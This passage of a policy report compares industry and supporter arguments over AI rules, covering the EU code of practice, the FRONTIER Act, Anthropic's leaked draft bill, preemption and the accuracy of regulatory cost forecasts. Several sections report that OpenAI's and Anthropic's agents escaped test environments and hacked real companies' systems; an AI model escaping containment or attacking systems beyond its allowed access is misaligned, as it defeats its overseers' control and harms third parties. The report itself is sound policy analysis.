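The other side's cost figures are no better. Richards cited a think tank's forecast that Colorado's 2024 act would eliminate up to 40,000 jobs and nearly $7 billion in output. Nobody tested that forecast, because the state never enforced the act. Richards also wrote that California's rules on automated decisions would cost businesses "half a billion dollars", but gave no source or time period. California estimated a first-year cost of $143 million.

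### The EU code of practice

The EU passed its AI Act in 2024, so the argument there has been over details. Under the Act, providers of general-purpose models must document them and have a policy for respecting copyright. If a model poses "systemic risk", its provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, secure it and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold.

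Independent experts wrote a code of practice to explain how to comply with the Act. Companies don't have to sign it, but those that do can use it to demonstrate compliance, while others must do so by other means. A group of providers complained in the *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code* that the second draft went beyond the Act on copyright, transparency, audits and the use of outside assessors. The paper is marked confidential but appears in the German parliament's lobbying register.

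This is a European version of the authority argument, and it had some basis on the question of outside assessors, because the Act's preamble mentions internal testing and independent external testing as alternatives. The providers called deep access for outside evaluators a "red line" and wanted those evaluators to work only through a programming interface, without the right to publish their results. They also repeated the American complaint about frequency, asking to re-evaluate a model after a material change instead of every six months.

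Other objections were weaker. The providers wanted to delete the measures for protecting stored weights, partly because intellectual property law already covers weights. That law lets a developer sue a thief but doesn't require the developer to prevent theft, and the public's interest is in prevention. The providers also wrote that rules for models a company uses only internally would be "disproportionate". The escape of OpenAI's agents during internal testing has made that position harder to defend.

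The drafters accepted some of these points in the final code of July 2025. They dropped large-scale discrimination from the list of systemic risks that every signatory must assess, as the providers had asked. They still required outside evaluation, except where a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the provider cannot find a qualified evaluator. They also kept six-monthly updates for a provider's most capable models, unless nothing relevant has changed.

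Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral were among the first to sign the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty and measures that went beyond the Act. Most of the largest American providers accepted a code that still required more than the position paper called for. They may have found the extra duties tolerable, or thought it riskier to face the Commission without signing.

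Refusing has become riskier since August 2, 2026, when the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, after both disclosed that agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems.

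Whether the Act covers those escapes is disputed. It exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this puts the incidents beyond the Commission's reach, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents did attack real companies. However, the Act defines real-world testing as testing that a provider does outside a laboratory or simulated environment to gather data, and OpenAI had meant to keep its agents inside one. The exemption would help the companies much less if the agents ran on models already on sale. The July break-in also happened before the Commission could impose fines, although the duties had applied for almost a year.

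California's two frontier AI bills had similar gaps in their coverage of models being tested. All three texts seem to be based on the assumption that most of the danger begins when a company releases a model.

### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, goes further than SB 53 on this point. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House on July 23, 2026, with two more sponsors from each party (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). They took it from the Great American AI Act, a broader draft they had published in June (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026).

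The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office sets out three tiers of developer. Each tier also has the duties of the tiers above it in this table.

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a transparency report for each model; report critical safety incidents |
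| Large | Also has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly compliance audit; report catastrophic risks, including from internal use |
| Very large | Also has over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending over 36 months | Accept continuing assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

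The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90. Renewal would require a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

The U.S. House of Representatives' bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), counts any "loss of control" of a frontier model as a "critical safety incident", whether or not anyone is hurt. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report the July break-in. Representative Erin Houchin, a sponsor, cited a test-environment escape that week as the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan release). Another sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add wording on containment (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language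 in FRONTIER Act*).

The vagueness argument has some basis in the bill's definitions. The bill does not define loss of control, so a developer might file a few reports or dozens depending on what the term means. OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times. Verifiers would also have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and there is no accepted way to measure either.

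A less obvious weakness is that the Commerce Department could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could extend the Act to those models. Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 ignored small models would apply here too.

### Anthropic's draft and its critics

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) and *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) describe how the bill differs from the FRONTIER Act.

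| Subject | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Need a federal licence and must show independence from the industry | Register with the Commerce Department; no licence or standards |
| Evaluator finds an imminent risk | Refers it to the department within 72 hours | Reports it to the department within 72 hours |
| Blocking a model | The Secretary issues an order, which the developer can challenge | The department must first persuade a federal court |
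| Updating the rules | The department sets minimum requirements for safety frameworks and reviews them every year | The department cannot set standards for evaluators or for what counts as safe |
| State powers | No new state duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reports | Similar, and states could not suspend a model because of catastrophic risk |

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, objected that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". A commenter named Chris had raised nearly the same worry about New York City's hiring law, where it proved accurate. Anthropic's draft would let a developer pay its evaluator as long as the fee did not depend on the result. That rules out the crudest conflict of interest, but an evaluator might still go easy on a client to be hired again.

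Critics also said the draft would make dangerous models harder to stop. The judge would have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. Hashim added that the judge would decide every question without deferring to the Commerce Department or the evaluators.

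The FRONTIER Act's sequence, with a short order first and a hearing afterwards, suits imminent risks better than going to a judge first. The draft applies only when the risk is already imminent, but the department would have to assemble a detailed technical case before it could act at all. Going to a judge first would help guard against misuse by an official who can switch off a company's main product, and judges can rule on emergency requests within hours. Hashim and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz both think that fear of the current administration explains the draft. Anthropic's preference isn't new. In 2024 it asked Wiener to amend SB 1047 to remove most enforcement before harm occurs.

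Hashim says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and the automation of AI research. A company spokesperson said it contained "sensible policies", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and said the company would revise it.

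### Preemption and the patchwork argument

Industry groups were asking for federal preemption of state AI laws before Congress had any common rule to offer. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. Republicans later dropped a block on them from a defence bill, according to the headline *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

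In September 2025, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) asked whether state AI laws might obstruct telecommunications services and so be open to preemption. More than 20 state attorneys general replied with objections that companies usually make to AI rules, according to PYMNTS's *Coalition of State AGs Push Back Against FCC Proposal* (2025). They wrote that the FCC had not defined "artificial intelligence", so its plan could reach software across the economy. They also argued that Congress had given the FCC no power over such software, and that the agency had identified no state law that obstructed telecommunications services. The objection about the missing definition is as sound here as it was when businesses raised it about California's draft rules.

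The White House's 2026 framework added a newer argument, that states should not regulate AI development at all because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security, Biometric Update reports. Unlike the patchwork argument, which is about the cost of conflicting rules, this one would apply even if every state passed an identical law.

Obernolte and Trahan's June draft offered a federal rule in exchange for preempting state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). LawAI called it the best federal attempt so far but opposed passing it as written, and wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers. The FRONTIER Act targets the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois but would leave generally applicable laws in place, so California's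 suit against OpenAI could probably continue. Under Anthropic's draft, a state court might be unable to suspend a model on catastrophic-risk grounds.

In a release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, the sponsors justify preemption as a way to prevent a "patchwork of state regulations". Differences among state laws burden frontier developers little today, because the three state laws are so alike. A better argument is that, in return for preemption, federal officials would gain licensed verifiers and emergency powers that none of the three state laws provides, and state attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. However, no state could add a duty if the federal rules proved too weak or if officials stopped enforcing them.

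Eleven AI bills in Congress cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). In late November CCIA, a tech trade group, was still campaigning for a single rulebook after the industry had lost preemption fights in the Senate and in Connecticut (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). If the FRONTIER Act passes, the Commerce Department will have 180 days to issue rules on safety frameworks, the licensing of verifiers and which changes to a model or framework trigger new duties, and will have to take public comments on all of them.

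## Which arguments proved accurate across the cases

If Congress passes the FRONTIER Act, commenters on the new rules will probably reuse the arguments from the eight cases, whose results so far are mixed.

| Argument | Where commenters made it | Verdict | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | SEC, banks, Colorado, federal frontier proposals | Partly borne out | Older law covered much of the conduct, but regulators later cut back two of the rules that banks relied on |
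| Overbreadth | SEC, New York City, California privacy rules, Colorado | Borne out for the SEC and California drafts, partly for Colorado, not for New York City | The SEC's own example covered a spreadsheet, and California narrowed its definition |
| Vagueness | SEC, New York City, California privacy rules, Colorado, SB 1047 | Borne out on the text | Lawyers still cannot say simply which hiring tools New York City's law covers |
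| Innovation cost | SEC, GDPR, New York City, California privacy rules, Colorado, SB 1047 | Partly borne out for the GDPR, otherwise mostly never tested | Investment in new EU ventures fell, while most of the other rules never took effect as written |
| Prematurity | SB 1047, open models, generative AI in banks | Not borne out on loss of control, otherwise never tested | OpenAI's agents escaped a test in July 2026 |
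| Patchwork | GDPR, California privacy rules, Colorado, frontier laws | Partly borne out | California and Colorado cover different decisions, but the state frontier laws are nearly alike |
| Authority | SEC, California privacy rules, federal reporting rule, EU code | Partly borne out for the SEC, otherwise never tested | A court rejected the SEC's reading of its powers over private funds |
| Gap | SEC, California privacy rules, frontier laws | Partly borne out | Robinhood itself said the SEC's main conduct rule did not apply to its business |
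| Loophole | New York City, California privacy rules, Colorado | Partly borne out for New York City, otherwise never tested | Few employers published audits, and auditors described clients using the definition to avoid coverage |

### Objections to the wording

The overbreadth argument has the best record of the nine, at least as a description of draft rules. In the SEC and California cases, opponents could point to wording that covered spreadsheets. Their accurate complaints were mostly about side effects, such as how a draft treated calculators or a shop's advertising on its own site. They were less accurate when they attacked a whole law, because they tended to leave out its exclusions, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce did in Colorado.

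The complaint that the law's definition is too broad is still fair in Colorado, although a covered business now has much less to do. Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026), in *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law*, point out that the 2026 act would cover a system that merely checks whether an answer falls within an acceptable range. They also consider its exclusions for tools such as spreadsheets narrow. In New York City, by contrast, vendors called the hiring law too broad, but almost no employers then published an audit.

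The vagueness argument was accurate about nearly every text, which limits its usefulness. Any general standard is unclear until officials, courts or industry practice settle its meaning. Who settles it matters more than whether the text is vague. In New York City, employers decided for themselves whether the law covered them, and *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) describes their discretion as "unfettered". Only nineteen audits appeared in the law's first six months.

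Unclear wording would have been riskier for firms under SB 1047 or Colorado's 2024 act, where an attorney general would have decided what it meant. But SB 1047 never became law, and nobody enforced the Colorado act. CFO Dive (2026) reports that xAI called the Colorado act's term "algorithmic discrimination" unconstitutionally vague, and that the act's replacement drops every reference to it. Legislators removed the term before any court could rule on xAI's claim.

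Objections about legal authority were seldom resolved, for the same reason. The only court ruling on an agency's power in these cases concerned a different set of SEC rules under the same statute. The industry won, but only on private funds. California's rule-review office approved the privacy agency's rules despite similar objections, though its approval is weaker evidence than a court ruling. State attorneys general, not just industry, also challenged an agency's authority when they opposed the FCC's plan to preempt state laws.

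### Redundancy and gaps

Opponents who call a rule redundant and supporters who see a gap disagree about whether older law already covers the conduct. Each side was partly right about the SEC's proposal, because older law covered investment advisers but not trading-app prompts that stop short of a recommendation.

The bank case is strong evidence that a redundancy argument depends on the older rule surviving. In its April 2026 bulletin, the OCC gave "industry feedback" as one reason for replacing the 2011 model guidance, so some of the pressure to replace it came from the same industry that had cited it as sufficient.

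Whether an older rule survived seems to depend on whether it was guidance, a regulation or a statute. Regulators could replace the model guidance without taking comments, while the CFPB had to open a docket to remove the effects test from a regulation. The duty to tell applicants why a lender refused them is in the statute itself and remains there. California also relied on old statutes when it sued OpenAI. A commenter who can cite a specific duty in an established statute therefore has a better argument that AI-specific rules are redundant than one who cites guidance. Legislators can still replace a statute, as Colorado's did with its AI act before anyone had enforced it.

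Whether a rule is enforced matters as much as whether it survives. The SEC's early AI cases were about false claims, not the app prompts that the 2023 proposal targeted. But new rules can also go unenforced or disappear, as the New York and Colorado laws show, so weakness in the old rules is not enough to justify a new one.

The argument that existing law leaves gaps was most convincing when opponents of new rules supplied the evidence, as Robinhood did. It was weakest when supporters described poor enforcement as a gap in the law, as EPIC did in its 2025 letter to the White House. For frontier models, the gap was mainly one of timing, because existing law let California sue after the July 2026 break-in but gave the state no routine way to check OpenAI's containment beforehand.

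### Economic forecasts

The GDPR is the only one of these laws whose effects on innovation researchers have properly measured. Opponents were right that new, data-dependent ventures would suffer, but later evidence did not support the early figures on lost investment. SB 53 has not driven the main developers out of California, though it requires little of them.

A forecast deserves less weight if commenters make the same one regardless of what the rule says, as business groups in Colorado did before and after legislators narrowed the law.

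These cases fit the hypothesis that narrow objections to wording do better than broad economic forecasts, but it needs two corrections. Nobody could test most of the forecasts, which doesn't make them wrong. Accuracy also seems to depend more on how specific a claim was than on whether it concerned wording or money. The memo that the California Chamber commissioned was right about the privacy agency's arithmetic, which anyone could repeat, but its forecast of lost innovation rested on a guess. Some narrow claims about wording were also wrong, such as the U.S. Chamber's account of what Colorado requires of a human reviewer.

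The patchwork argument was accurate where laws differed in which decisions they cover, as California's and Colorado's do, and weak where they differed mainly in deadlines and fines. New York and California set different deadlines for reporting AI incidents, but a developer can meet both by following whichever is shorter for each incident. Supporters of a common rule in Europe were too optimistic, because national regulators still argued over how to apply it.

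People who call a rule premature predict that waiting will reduce the uncertainty without much harm. After the veto of SB 1047, waiting produced information, first from an expert group and then from agents that broke out of a test, which showed that the worry about losing control was not hypothetical. Regulators as well as industry make this kind of argument. Bank regulators gave a similar reason for leaving generative and agentic AI out of their 2026 guidance.

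### Loopholes and promised benefits

The evidence does not show that supporters generally foresee loopholes better than benefits. New York City is the only case in which supporters made both kinds of prediction before a law took effect and researchers later checked them. The loophole prediction was partly right and the hoped-for benefits did not appear, but a missing audit is much easier to notice than a fall in discrimination.

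SB 53 is a counterexample. Supporters who said it would make companies report a loss of control missed, or did not mention, that companies must do so only if someone is hurt. Nobody can check the loophole predictions for California's privacy rules or for Colorado before 2027.

Supporters of rules rarely gave a number that anyone could check later. The European Commission's forecast of savings from the GDPR was an exception, but none of the later studies measured those savings. Officials who remove rules can also lack a checkable number, as the CFPB did when it ended the effects test.

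### How accurate cost forecasts usually are

Economists have compared forecasts with results for environmental and workplace rules since at least 1980, which gives a rough base rate for how accurate such forecasts are. *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) examined 28 rules, mostly from the EPA and the workplace-safety regulator OSHA. It compared the agency's estimate of each rule's direct costs with a later study of the actual costs, and counted an estimate as accurate if it was within about 25% of the result. Agencies overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated that of three.

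This doesn't mean that complying was cheaper than expected, because total costs also fall when fewer plants comply. Suppose an agency correctly predicts that complying will cost each plant $200,000, but it expects 100 plants to comply and only 50 do. The total cost is half the forecast, and the public gets only about half the benefit. Harrington and colleagues found that this kind of error was common. For EPA and OSHA rules, estimates of the cost per unit were often accurate, and when they were wrong they were too low about as often as too high. An earlier version of the study, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), gives the example of OSHA's 1976 standard for coke ovens, on which industry spent far less than expected, mainly because many plants did not fully comply.

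New York City's hiring law looks similar. Employers seem to have spent little on audits, largely because few had them done. The low total is therefore not evidence that an audit is cheap, and vendors who warned about the cost may have been right.

Innovation also led to overestimates. According to the 1999 paper, officials once expected that farmers would have to destroy at least 17,000 cattle under a limit of 0.5 parts per million on hexachlorobenzene. Farmers adapted and had to destroy only three. Estimates for rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable pollution permits, were the most consistently too high, perhaps because these rules let firms look for the cheapest method.

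These comparisons concern agencies' estimates, but most forecasts in comment letters come from industry, whose record is probably worse. Simpson (2011), in *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?*, summarises the earliest comparison, from 1980, in which industry had overestimated capital costs for four of five rules and the EPA for three of five. Simpson also describes a 1997 study by Hart Hodges, in which early estimates, mostly from industry, were more than double the later figures for 11 of 12 rules. Harrington and colleagues criticised Hodges's study because some of its comparisons were between an early forecast and a later one, not an actual cost.

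Simpson, an EPA economist, also argues that a majority of overestimates does not prove bias. Suppose ten rules are each forecast to cost $100 million, and nine turn out to cost $80 million and one $280 million. The forecasts are right on average, yet nine out of ten are too high. Averaging the ratio of forecast to result is also misleading. If a rule with a $100 million forecast is equally likely to cost $50 million or $150 million, the ratio will be either 2 or 0.67, which averages 1.33 even though the forecast is unbiased.

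Simpson ran a better test by fitting a line to 18 pairs of forecasts and results. Unbiased forecasts should produce a line through zero with a slope of one. The data were consistent with that, but 18 pairs are too few to reliably detect a moderate bias. Simpson's main conclusion is that the estimates were inaccurate, whichever way they leaned. Simpson also summarises a 2005 review by the White House budget office, which found a more even split than earlier reviews, with 16 overestimates, 12 underestimates and 12 roughly accurate estimates.

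Newer reviews have found smaller biases or reached no single conclusion. Morgenstern (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, made 34 comparisons in nine new case studies and found a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits. The overestimated benefits are a reason to discount supporters' forecasts as well as opponents'.

*A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) covers 28 peer-reviewed studies of 13 EPA rules. For nearly 70% of the rules, firms complied in substantially different ways than the EPA had expected. Only a few of the studies provided evidence on total cost. The journal version, *A Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (2023), concludes that agencies most often misjudged new technology and what would have happened without the rule. A simple estimate of audit fees would miss responses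 such as the New York employer's decision to drop its automated tools for local jobs.

There are hardly any results from AI rules to compare with the forecasts. *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S.?* reports an experiment in which language models estimated the cost of California's rules and the federal reporting proposal. Their estimates were consistently much higher than the official ones, which the article presents as a sign that officials underestimate costs. But both sets of estimates are forecasts, so the difference between them doesn't show which is more accurate.

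### The $91,000 estimate

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act is the best-known case of an agency estimate that looked far too low. Congress passed the act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404(a) requires a public company's managers to assess its internal controls, the checks that keep its accounts reliable, and section 404(b) requires an outside auditor to attest to that assessment. The SEC first estimated that this would add five hours of work to each annual and quarterly filing. An official in Intel's legal department wrote that the estimate was too low by at least a factor of 100. The SEC raised it to 383 hours, or about $91,000, a year for each company, excluding auditors' fees.

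Large companies spent much more. According to Euromoney's *Survey finds SOx compliance costs exceed estimates*, the first-year cost in March 2005 was about $4.36 million per company, including $1.3 million paid to auditors for the attestation. The companies had also underestimated the cost, expecting in January 2004 to spend $1.94 million. Sneller and Langendijk (2007) studied the European division of one company listed in the United States and found that its staff spent about 12 times as many hours on the assessment as the SEC had first estimated.

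Lee argues in *About That $91,000* that critics misread the SEC's estimate. The SEC produced it to comply with a paperwork law that requires agencies to estimate the hours a rule adds. It therefore left out attestation, travel and software. It also left out the cost of maintaining good controls, because the SEC considered them already required by a 1977 law. Lee knows of no study that has tested the figure on those terms. However, the SEC also used it to put the total cost of implementing section 404(a) at about $1.24 billion a year, so readers had some reason to treat it as a full forecast.

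The figure may even have been adequate for small companies. *Attempting to Answer the $91,000 Question* (2008) reports that Lord & Benoit, a consultancy that helps them comply, put small companies' average first-year cost at $78,474.

Part of the problem with Section 404 was therefore that the SEC counted too few kinds of cost. Lee writes that the SEC has since begun to separate paperwork from other compliance costs. Its 2023 proposal on predictive analytics did this, but still left out the number of tools each firm would have to check.

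### How far eight cases can support a general claim

Eight cases are too few to establish how often an argument is right. An argument that proved correct in three out of three independent tests could still have a true success rate as low as about 37%, because an argument with that rate would be right in all three about 5% of the time. Most of the arguments in the table have had fewer than three clear tests. The tests are also not independent, because some organisations, such as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and EPIC, commented in several of the cases.

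The cases probably make AI rules look more contentious than they usually are. They are prominent disputes with long records, and six of the eight are mainly American. A rule that drew few objections and worked without controversy would be less likely to attract researchers or auditors. Research on regulatory costs has a similar selection problem. Fraas and colleagues note that studies of power plants dominate this research because the government collects detailed data on the plants. Harrington and colleagues sometimes could not find the evidence behind experts' recollections that a rule's costs had been clearly overestimated or underestimated.

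Objections that change a rule's text create a less obvious bias. If officials tend to fix the problems that commenters describe most convincingly, the forecasts left to test are the ones officials found unpersuasive, and opponents will look less accurate than they were. This could matter, because *DOCKET* (2026), a dataset of 17,198 proposed federal rules and 42.3 million comments, shows that commenters target specific provisions and that agencies adopt some of their wording. But Tran and colleagues cite computational studies that find, at best, weak associations between what commenters request and what final rules contain, so the bias may be small.

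Commenters can also get credit for defeating wording that the agency never meant to keep. Harrington and colleagues describe a conventional view in Washington that agencies propose strict rules expecting to soften them, partly to make firms reveal information about their costs. Commissioner Uyeda suspected the SEC of something similar. An accurate objection to such a draft can be little evidence of what the agency would have done without it.

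Delay can make an accurate warning look false. In the 1999 paper, Harrington and colleagues imagine an industry that protests against a rule, wins a postponement, and uses the time to find cheaper ways to comply. People later cite the protest as a false alarm, although the cost might have been close to the forecast if the rule had taken effect at once. Colorado's replacement act postponed and reduced businesses' duties, so low costs in 2027 would be weak evidence about whether the 2024 warnings were accurate.

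Several verdicts in the table depend on what counts as harm. For the GDPR, I counted lost ventures as a harm, but someone who thinks many of those ventures depended on misusing personal data could count some of the loss as a benefit. On SB 1047, someone who takes "harm" to mean mass casualties would say the prematurity argument has not failed, because nothing on that scale has happened. The overbreadth verdict on California is also disputable. When a manager has reviewed an applicant's score, the employer may see a notice about the score as needless, while the rejected applicant may see it as the purpose of the rule.

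Other verdicts depend on missing evidence or unresolved lawsuits. A strict reader could call the loophole prediction about New York City's law untested, because nobody knows how many employers use software that the law covers. The redundancy verdict on banks could change if the courts hearing the lawsuits over the CFPB's rule decide that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act never allowed the effects test.
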